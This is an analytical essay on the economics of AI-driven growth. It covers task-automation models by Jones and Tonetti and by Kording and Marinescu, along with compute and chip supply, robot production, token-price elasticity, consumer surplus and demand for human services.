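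Automation also moves workers onto fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. At σ = 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent raises the measured productivity of labour by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. Measured productivity actually grew by 2.3 percent a year, which implies slightly negative baseline growth. Nearly all TFP growth therefore has to come from machines improving faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950.

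This result depends heavily on the automation rate that ChatGPT reported. If the true rate was half that, automation would explain only 1.2 points of labour productivity growth, leaving up to 1.1 points for the baseline. The minimum gap between machines and people would then drop from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that automation had contributed much. The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, which is plausible but untested.

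In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and put the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more. By March they had lowered that estimate to 3 points or more across the industries they studied. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to find the margin of error. That would show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent, but checking whether they are right would require independent records of how firms did each task in, say, 1957.

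### Two simulated futures

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that research drives automation. New ideas make machines more productive, so machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and some of it funds more research, which produces more ideas. Ideas also get harder to find, as in the equation Jones published in 1995. They set β to 3 here, so when the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort produces an eighth as much growth.

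The slower of the model's two runs continues the trend of the private business sector. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. The faster run treats the whole economy like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so some limit outside the model would restrain income.

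The faster run starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, while the IMF forecasts 2.3 percent for the United States in 2026. The US economy isn't on that path today, and moving onto it would take a visible jump in growth within a few years.

Each run has three versions, which differ in how far machines take over tasks from humans. In the first, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In the second, about 3 percent of tasks are never automated. In the third, the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

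In models where some tasks always require people, the economy ends up with what economists call Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, yet their wages have to keep up with those in industries where productivity has risen sharply. The quartet therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and spending shifts towards whatever is hard to improve. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at the tasks still left to them.

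Machines would be doing 97 percent of all tasks by then, so AI would dominate the economy in the sense of doing most of the work. But nearly all income would go to workers, because only their labour would be scarce. Growth would also have levelled off, though AI might still be improving.

In the slower run of the simulation, the path of output is indistinguishable for about 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do every task. The tasks that might stay human are the last ones machines would take over, so whether machines can do them makes no difference until the other tasks are automated. If people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023 and machines took over 1.7 percent of the remainder each year, the human share would take more than a century to fall to 3 percent. It falls to that level sooner in the simulation because automation speeds up. Neither decades of accelerating growth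 nor decades of slow growth would therefore prove whether AI can eventually do every task.

The slower run is also closer to an explosion than its modest growth rates suggest. Jones and Tonetti derive a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / output growth

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1. The faster run has a Φ of about 2. The slower run has a Φ of 0.95, so in this model its growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but only after a very long transition.

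Small changes to the inputs determine whether the model predicts explosive growth. With a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the formula gives the slower run a Φ of 1.3, which implies explosive growth. With half the automation rate that ChatGPT reported, Φ is about 0.6, and growth would settle at a little over 1 percent a year. The data don't show which of these cases is right. The forecast of a slow start seems fairly robust, since the January version gave nearly the same result (output 19 percent above trend by 2060, compared with 13 percent in the March version). The model is a much weaker guide to long-run growth.

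### Easier substitution and reorganized work

The model treats σ as fixed, but people usually find more ways around a shortage when they have longer to look for them. A builder who can't hire electricians this month has to wait. Over ten years, builders could switch to factory-made rooms with the wiring already in place. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects more generally that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to more than forty years of data, and AI may change the parameters they treat as permanent. Coey's examples are about research, where AI could help scientists combine old ideas or choose better experiments, but σ could change for similar reasons. In the table above, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from automating cognitive work from 19 percent to 238 percent when freed workers stay idle.

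Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* that most organizations still use AI to speed up workflows designed before it existed. They think this, more than any lack of capability, explains why the disruption many people expect hasn't fully arrived. If they are right, we can infer little from today's productivity figures about how much human work a redesigned firm would need.

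*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, where firms can let AI carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. Suppose a report takes five steps and AI can do all but the third. Someone has to take over the half-finished work, do the third step and hand it back. If AI becomes able to do the third step, the firm saves the labour for that step and for both handovers. A small improvement in AI can therefore raise productivity a lot after a long period in which improvements brought little, so a flat stretch in the economic return on AI may come just before a jump.

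Coey also objects that the model spreads innovation across all tasks, when firms have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks. Jones told Stanford alumni in May 2026 that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, which supports Coey on the incentive. A company that automated the last expensive step in building a house would make a fortune. But this incentive has existed for decades in health care and education, and the historical data already include attempts to make them cheaper. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes research on hard-to-automate tasks more successful, as well as more profitable.

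Coey's other point about bottlenecks seems stronger. In the model, better machines never make a person better at a task that people still do. In practice, people and machines often work on a task together. An electrician, for example, might find a fault in half the time with an AI system reading the circuit diagrams. Finding the fault and fixing it could be treated as separate tasks, with AI automating the first, but the list of tasks would then have to be much finer than the hundred or so that ChatGPT listed for each industry. When some tasks stay human forever, long-run growth settles at the rate at which people improve at them, so if AI helped people improve by 3 percent a year, long-run growth would be 3 percent instead of 0.5.

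### Faster automation

Coey suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a third input alongside machines and people. Companies can build more of them by investing, so they would relieve the shortage of human labour. The existing model can already represent digital workers as machines that have become good at many tasks at once. The disagreement is therefore about how fast machines become that capable, and the past rate of 1.7 percent a year may not predict the future rate well.

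Peter McCluskey, writing on the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario from a later run of Jones and Tonetti's model. He thinks that about a decade ago, what AI systems learned on one task began to carry over to others, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect. He expects general-purpose robots that match a typical person by about 2030.

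Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some kinds of work for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. His evidence is METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which cover mostly software, and he says he is extending the pattern to physical work. That is a large extrapolation, and even among computer tasks METR found AI much weaker at those that call for judgement.

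McCluskey also needs automation to happen far faster than it has in the past. If people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, cutting that to 1 percent by 2030 would mean automating about a third of the remaining tasks every year, roughly twenty times the historical rate. His forecast is about what AI and robots will be able to do, and firms could take years to put those abilities to use. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the American defence agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

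McCluskey adds that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, this is true if machines can do every task. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, which the economy can keep adding to, and growth explodes for any value of σ. Until then, σ determines how much each wave of automation is worth. If energy or a raw material became the scarce input, how easily other inputs could replace it would matter for the same reason.

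Coey's remaining objection is that the model has one stock of ideas for everything, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Davidson and colleagues include this feedback loop among the many they model. In their simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Since both models allow for bottlenecks, most of the difference between six years and seventy-five comes from their assumptions about how fast machines take over tasks and whether AI can improve itself separately from the rest of the economy.

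### How little human time work requires

How far AI can raise total output depends on how much work has to stay human, and almost nobody has measured that. Studies of how people spend their time don't measure it directly, but they can be used for rough estimates. *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016) reports that 57 American doctors, observed for 430 hours, spent 27 percent of the working day face to face with patients and 49 percent on electronic records and desk work. If only the time with patients has to stay human, Amdahl's law implies that a doctor could treat at most 3.7 times as many people.

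But the study measured what doctors did, and they may not need to do all of it. Some of the conversation might be small talk, or questions the patient could answer beforehand. If half of it is unnecessary, the limit doubles to 7.4. Some of the paperwork, on the other hand, may involve medical judgement that only a doctor can provide. If that takes another 13 percent of the day, the limit falls to 2.5. The study can't settle this, because it recorded how long each activity took and couldn't determine the minimum time needed.

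A legal requirement for a human doesn't determine how much a task limits output. If a radiologist has to sign every report but AI reads the scan reliably, the human part could shrink to a few seconds per patient. This is hard to predict, though. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more of them, at higher pay, and Jones attributes this to the many other tasks in the job. Those tasks limit output for now, but the number of radiologists doesn't show how much of their time hospitals could do without.

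A better measure would start from results. For example, researchers could compare clinics that treat similar patients equally well and count all the human hours behind each patient treated, including hours shifted to outside firms or to the patients themselves. Economists have had methods for this kind of comparison, called frontier analysis, since the 1970s, and use them to find hospitals or bank branches that get the same results with the fewest inputs. The lowest number of hours at any clinic is an upper limit on what the work requires. The work could require far fewer hours, since there may not yet be a clinic organized around AI.

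Repeating the comparison every year would make it much more informative. If the best clinics keep needing fewer human hours, they have not yet reached the minimum share of work that humans must do. If their hours stop falling for several years while AI keeps improving and clinics keep reorganizing, they have probably come close to a real weak link. Researchers would have to do this for many occupations, because they could infer little about the minimum in construction from the minimum in medicine. They could use the same records to check ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines take over tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a lasting rise in that rate from 1.7 percent a year towards the computer industry's 4 percent would mean that the economy was moving from the slower path to the faster one.

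## Physical work, machines and computing power as a limit

Many of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to stay human for decades require physical presence. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, treat this as a general limit on what AI can add. They divide all production into an intelligence input, which covers work that people could do remotely, and a physical input, which covers everything else. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical because they have to happen on site, even though they take a lot of thought.

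### Intelligence saturation

Output depends on both inputs:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1−τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the physical input, I is the intelligence input and τ is the weight on the physical one. The exponent ρ sets the elasticity of substitution between them, σ = 1/(1−ρ), so this is the weak-link formula with only two tasks. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and I^ρ shrinks to zero as intelligence grows. Output then approaches a ceiling:

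maximum output = τ^(1/ρ) × P

Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. In a school, for example, the physical input is teachers and classrooms, and the intelligence input is the teaching materials. Suppose the two have equal weight and σ is 0.6. Materials twice as good raise learning by 36 percent. Materials ten times as good multiply learning by 2.1, and materials a hundred times as good multiply it by 2.6. Learning can't rise past about 2.8 times its original level, however good the materials, because the school still has the same teachers and classrooms.

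Kording and Marinescu have no direct measure of this σ either, so they use 0.6, an estimate for machines and workers in American manufacturing. They set τ at 0.2 for illustration. Solving their equations with these values gives a maximum output about 18 times that of the same economy with no automation. A larger physical weight would lower this maximum, but AI could transform an economy before intelligence saturates.

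Kording and Marinescu also use the model to predict wages, holding the stocks of machines and AI fixed while AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks. The extra intelligence makes physical work more productive, which raises wages. But displaced workers move into physical jobs, so more people share the same machines, which lowers wages. With the baseline values, wages rise by about a third by the time AI does about 30 percent of intelligence tasks, then fall until they are only slightly higher than at the start.

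Kording and Marinescu chose two of the weights to make this hump visible, so it isn't a forecast. With τ at 0.35, wages never fall. In the baseline economy, wages also rise and then flatten out, without falling, if the stock of AI doubles every two years or faster during the transition.

If the two inputs are substitutes, there is no ceiling. In the school example, children would learn just as well at home from an AI tutor, so better software could replace teachers and classrooms without limit. Kording and Marinescu simulate this case with σ = 1.33 and a stock of AI that doubles every two years. In their simulation, wages fall as automation nears completion, because customers can switch from physical services to cheap virtual ones. They then grow slowly and without limit, as long as AI keeps growing.

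School closures during the pandemic suggest that the inputs are complements, since American districts that taught remotely had significantly worse results. But those pupils had video lessons, which are a poor guide to what a good AI tutor could do. Kording and Marinescu also cite broader evidence that computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, even though the cost of computing halved roughly every two years. This is consistent with saturation, but a simpler explanation is that computers could do only a few kinds of cognitive work.

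### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988, is that tasks people find effortless, such as walking across a cluttered room or picking up a cup, take far more computation than tasks people find hard, such as long division. Erdil attributes the pattern to what human brains evolved to do well. He estimated in 2025 that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. On this view, AI's advantage shrinks as it moves on to the tasks that brains do best, and it reaches physical tasks last.

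Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out what this could mean for workers. He starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which people or computers can do each task:

work done = human labour + compute/α

Restrepo assumes that α, the compute needed to replace one unit of human work, is finite for every essential task, so machines can do all of them given enough compute. A worker then earns no more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job, and the labour share falls towards zero. Bara assumes that α is infinite for some essential physical tasks, so people always do those tasks and the labour share settles at a positive constant.

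The share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive and physical work is exactly 1. Output then has no ceiling, because adding cognitive work always raises it. If σ were below 1, output would level off, as in Kording and Marinescu's model, and nearly all income would go to physical workers, as it goes to workers in Jones and Tonetti's simulation.

An infinite α is hard to defend, because a human brain controls a body in real time with finite resources. Erdil puts the brain at about 10^15 calculations per second, which is the bottom of the range Bara gives for robot control. If α is large but finite, physical work is still automated, but later. Bara's numerical example puts the delay at 92 years, but it uses the world's computing capacity per second where it should use the capacity per year. Correcting this cuts the delay to about six years. The example also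 has only 500,000 workers. With a billion, the corrected delay would be about 44 years if compute grew by 22 percent a year, as Bara assumes, and about eight years if it tripled every year.

Robots may be limited more by their control than by their bodies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a human-guided surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg without tearing the membrane, though the source is the manufacturer's advertisement. The paper also compares general-purpose robots that control themselves to an extremely drunk person. If control is the main problem, better AI could solve much of it.

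### Computing power compared with human brains

Cognitive work needs physical equipment too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the supply of AI chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on each chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

Erdil estimates that at the end of 2024 all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do 4 × 10^21 calculations per second, as much as 4 million human brains. The world now has about ten times as much AI computing power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the largest sites, some of them unfinished, have a capacity equivalent to 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 27 percent of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 44 million. An H100 does about 10^15 calculations per second, the same as one brain on Erdil's estimate, so the world's AI chips match the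 brains of about half a percent of its 8.2 billion people.

Erdil suggested that AI work would become more economically important than human work at around the point where chips match human brains, which he expected to take about 20 years. If the stock of compute keeps tripling every year, chips would reach that point in about five years. But each added H100-equivalent currently costs very roughly $30,000, including buildings. Even if chips keep getting 30 percent more cost-effective each year, 8 billion H100-equivalents would cost about $65 trillion in 2031, or half of today's world output.

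Erdil's threshold may also be much too high. It counts every human brain around the clock, whereas a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If a billion people did remote work, 230 million chips running day and night could match their working hours. That is about five times the present stock. The estimate of a single brain's computing power is very uncertain, so this comparison can't show when compute will run short.

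### What a chip earns

Revenue per chip is a more direct measure. In 2025 Erdil estimated it at about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, close to world output per person, and found that it hadn't grown since ChatGPT came out. Dividing the $200 billion market of August 2026 by 44 million chips gives about $4,500. Much of this drop may come from better counts of chips. Epoch AI's later figures imply nearly 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, while Erdil assumed a few million. The 44 million also includes chips in China, whose revenue is missing from the $200 billion, and chips that do other work, such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

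Figures for a single company avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its revenue run rate was then about $9 billion, or $7,600 per H100-equivalent. No such count exists for late 2026, but Anthropic's spending on compute shows a similar pattern. The first two spending figures below come from reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the third comes from Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The revenue figures follow from the growth rates in Anthropic's prospectus.

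| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Spending on compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3 billion | $1.60 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6 billion | $1.90 |
| Third | $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | $1.70 |

Revenue more than tripled, but revenue per dollar of compute hardly changed. If that continues, AI companies can grow only about as fast as they can pay for more computing. Erdil estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people could do remotely. If each chip brought in $10,000 a year, AI companies would need 2 billion chips to earn that much, about 45 times as many as exist.

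AI could do the same work with fewer chips if each chip did more. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did nearly 1.8 times as much work. If revenue per chip stays flat while work per chip rises, the price of the work must be falling. AI could then take over most remote work while earning far less than $20 trillion.

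### Chips and electricity

The supply of chips is still growing very fast. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to his *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom's shipments of the TPU chips it supplies to Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers still wanted more.

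In May 2026, Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that the amount of text customers wanted AI models to process was growing much faster than the capacity to process it. By then, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year. Memory chips have also become scarce. According to Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here*, the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson expects the shortage to ease only when new factories open in 2028.

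So far the leading AI companies have partly escaped this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will be using about 80 percent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total supply. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Slower growth in compute wouldn't stop progress, since companies could still replace old chips and find better methods.

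Electricity could also become a limit. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. OpenAI's data centres use about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 2 billion chips would need 2,200 gigawatts, more than 400 times New York City's use. Newer chips use less power for the same work, so the real figure would be lower. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a government-backed projection that data centres will use between 6.7 and 12 percent of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. Difficulty getting permits may therefore contribute as much to a power shortage as a lack of fuel.

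### Factories that build factories

All these limits depend on the assumption that the stock of machines grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* challenges that assumption by describing how machines could build more machines, as they do in Trammell and Korinek's model. If AI can design and direct robots that do nearly all skilled manual work, those robots can build factories, power plants, chips and more robots. In Kording and Marinescu's terms, P would start to grow by itself, and the ceiling on output would rise with it.

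How fast industry can grow depends on how long a factory takes to build another one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which building a factory takes two years, and three quarters of factories are building new ones at any time. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. This is fast but not absurd, since large modern factories take one to three years to build, and Tesla's first Shanghai factory took ten months. Energy wouldn't stop this growth soon, because sunlight falling on less than 2 percent of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as people now use.

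Nothing like this is happening yet. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025. Factories installed just over 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China.

| Input | Recent growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents | 360% | 5 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 150% | 9 months |
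| Industrial robots in use | 9% | 8 years |
| US capital of all kinds (1987–2024) | 3.4% | 21 years |

The price of AI has also fallen much faster than the price of robots. Kording and Marinescu cite estimates that the cost of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the price of the average industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years. That is one halving every 13 years, and the decline has been slowing.

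General-purpose robots could get cheaper much faster, because manufacturers have made so few. If their cost fell by a fifth each time cumulative production doubled, as it has for solar panels, it would drop by 97.5 percent after between 16 and 17 doublings, when factories would be making a billion robots a year. Even at one doubling a year, that would take until the early 2040s.

Robots also have to learn physical work before any of this can start. The argument is strongest as an account of what happens after AI has overcome Moravec's paradox, and it is little help in predicting when that will be. Early growth would be gradual because people would build the first generations of robots. Every essential step, from mining to repairs, would also need to be automated, because any step that still needed people would limit growth.

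### Prices that would show a physical limit

If physical work is limiting output, it should become more expensive relative to cognitive work. An hour of an electrician's or a carer's time, for example, would rise in price compared with a translation or a piece of software. The share of workers in physical jobs should also rise as people leave work that AI has taken over. In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can't lower wages unless this share rises. A 2025 study they cite suggests that it hadn't yet risen. Some physical occupations, such as preparing and serving food, were losing share because firms that didn't use AI grew more slowly.

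A shortage of compute has a different effect, because cognitive work itself runs on chips. If chips become more expensive and nothing else changes, the price of AI's work rises. It can fall only if each chip's output grows faster than its price. If rental prices rose 30 percent but each chip did 1.8 times as much work, each piece of work would still be about 28 percent cheaper to produce.

Rising prices for chips and power would suggest that AI is near a ceiling if growth in new computing capacity also fell well below 2.5-fold a year. High chip prices alone are not enough evidence, because strong demand also raises them. At present prices are up, but supply is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the shortage is slowing AI's expansion but hasn't stopped it.

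The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 806,000 robot installations in 2029, which implies growth of only about 7 percent a year from 2026. If installations far exceeded this forecast while robot prices fell quickly, machines would be starting to relieve the shortage of physical work.

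## Falling prices, limited demand and the preference for human work

Even if chips, power and robots were plentiful, AI companies would still need customers. Their market could stop growing even as AI becomes more capable if price cuts reduce total spending on AI, if people with more money would rather spend it on human work, or if automation takes away customers' incomes.

### Price cuts and total spending

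AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that can be a word or part of one. Kostov, in *The State of the AI Economy*, cites a newsletter's summary of an Exponential View estimate that every 10 percent cut in token prices raises use by 12 to 18 percent. Customers then pay 90 percent of the old price for 112 to 118 percent of the old quantity, so total spending rises by 1 percent (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008) to 6 percent (0.90 × 1.18 = 1.062). Use has to rise by 11 percent to keep spending level after such a cut.

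The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If ε is the same at every price,

new spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1−ε)

Exponential View's range corresponds to an ε between about 1.1 and 1.6. When ε is below 1, each price cut instead reduces total spending. The table sets spending before the cut at 100.

| Extra use after a 10% price cut | ε | Spending after a 10% cut | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
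|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.57 | 106 | 372 | 1,386 |
| 12% | 1.08 | 101 | 119 | 142 |
| 8.8% | 0.8 | 98 | 63 | 40 |
| 5.4% | 0.5 | 95 | 32 | 10 |

So far, companies have spent more on AI as tokens have become cheaper. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, compares this to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. But for price cuts alone to explain the twelvefold rise in Anthropic's revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026, prices would have had to fall by about 99 percent, even at the highest elasticity in the table. Most of the growth must have come from better models and new customers, which raise use at any given price. They also make elasticity hard to estimate, since it's easy to mistake the effect of a better model for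 the effect of a price cut.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoid this problem by comparing companies that run the same open-source model at different prices. When one company cuts its price by 1 percent, customers use it about 1.1 percent more. But some of that increase comes from customers who leave its competitors and from software that automatically sends requests to cheaper providers. If every company cut its price at once, none would win customers from the others. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller, which would put it below 1 in the short run. They leave the long run open, because firms take time to find uses for cheaper AI.

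### Customers who don't need the best model

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen sharply. Du (2026) finds a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026, but no clear downward trend for flagship models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid held fairly steady during 2025, because customers kept moving to better models as the old ones became cheaper. AI companies' revenue depends on this habit. If customers decide that last year's model is good enough, the average price will drop towards the price of that model, which is falling fast.

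There are signs that this has started. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a spending-management platform for businesses. The average price that American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, so use had to grow by 69 percent to keep spending level. Some of the fall came from price cuts, including an 80 percent cut on an OpenAI model, but customers also switched to cheaper models. The most capable models' share of use fell from 53 to 45 percent in about a month. The top 1 percent of spenders, who supply about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August.

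If this continued for a year, it would be good evidence that the economic return on further capability was levelling off. One month's fall is weak evidence, especially in August, when many people are on holiday. Anthropic's run rate was still climbing in November.

How much capability customers want depends on what they use it for. In December 2025, the best model scored above 0.7 on an index of test results, yet about 90 percent of the tokens in Demirer and colleagues' data came from models that scored 0.6 or less. Programmers used much more capable models than translators did. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans attributes the surge in demand in early 2026 to essentially one use, software development, which is a fairly small field. Unless another such use appears, the market could level off once most programmers have as much AI as they want.

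The rental price of chips gives a rough check on demand across all uses. If AI systems needed less computing for each job and customers ordered no more jobs, chips would stand idle and rents would fall. Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* finds that rents for a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, had risen past their May peak, at about $6.17 an hour, while token prices were falling. That fits elastic demand, but it also fits a steady arrival of new customers who would have come even if token prices had not fallen.

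### Why computing's share of the economy shrank

Computers are a precedent for a technology that spread widely but remained a small part of the economy. Jones puts information technology's share of US value added at only about 3 to 4.5 percent since 1985, and he argues that the share fell as computers spread because their prices dropped so quickly.

An elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else only slightly below 1 could explain this fall. Suppose the share fell from 4.5 to 3 percent over forty years while the price of computing halved every two years. The price would have fallen about a millionfold, and an elasticity of 0.97 would explain the smaller share. The information technology sector also sells software and services, whose prices fell much less. If the sector's average price fell only a hundredfold, the elasticity would be about 0.91. Both figures include the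 effect of everything people invented to do with cheap computers, from spreadsheets to video calls. Without those inventions, the share would have fallen much further.

Moore's law describes the regular doubling of the computing that a dollar buys. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, an interview with Patel, Philip Trammell, now head of economics at Epoch, offers what he calls a pessimistic version, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. AI has interrupted this pattern, since renting an H100 chip cost more in mid-2026 than three years earlier. If people keep finding new uses for AI that quickly, computing's share of the economy should rise rather than shrink.

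A shrinking share of the economy can be a sign of abundance. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, gives the example of artificial light. Lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and by the 1990s the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000. A reader commented that each person now uses about 13,000 times as much light. If both figures are right, spending on light per person fell by about two thirds.

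### Benefits that don't appear in revenue

Economists call the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay the consumer surplus. Suppose 100 people want an AI tutor, and the first would pay at most $1, the second $2, and so on up to $100. At a price of $50, 51 of them buy it. The company earns $2,550, and its customers get $1,275 of surplus. If competitors then force the price down to $1, all 100 people buy it and the surplus rises to $4,950. Revenue falls by 96 percent, to $100, even though nearly twice as many people have a tutor and the total benefit (revenue plus surplus) is about a third larger.

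Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the American consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year by early 2026, nearly as much as the whole world was paying for AI in August. The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, thinks the figure is too high and criticizes an earlier comparison of $97 billion of consumer value in 2024 with $7 billion of revenue. The $7 billion covered only four companies, and he counts about $49 billion of American AI revenue for 2025. The gap between benefit and revenue is therefore probably real but much smaller than the earlier comparison suggested. Exponential View, in a report that DeLong quotes in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, also warns that revenue may understate the social gains.

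Falling AI revenue can result from abundance or failure. If customers are getting more useful work done with AI, it has become cheap, but if they are getting less done, they have lost interest. Token counts are a poor measure of useful work because an agent can use over a thousand times as much computing as a chat, and some of it may be wasted. Completed jobs would be a better measure. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. If that became common, the price of a finished job would be much easier to track.

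### Goods that people want from other people

When cheap AI saves people money, they can spend it on other things. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* points out that when machines took over farming, food became so cheap that workers kept a large share of income. Former farm workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. But people might also keep paying for human work that a machine could do equally well.

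In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects what he calls the relational sector to become a large part of the economy. This sector consists of goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. It includes art and live music, along with much of teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. Starbucks tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per café.

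The argument depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 percent. As AI makes ordinary goods cheaper, people have more money left over. They spend most of it on things with a high income elasticity, and Imas thinks human services are prominent among these. Baumol's cost disease also raises the share of spending that goes to human services, because services that stay hard to automate become relatively expensive. But Imas cites work by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that attributes over 75 percent of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

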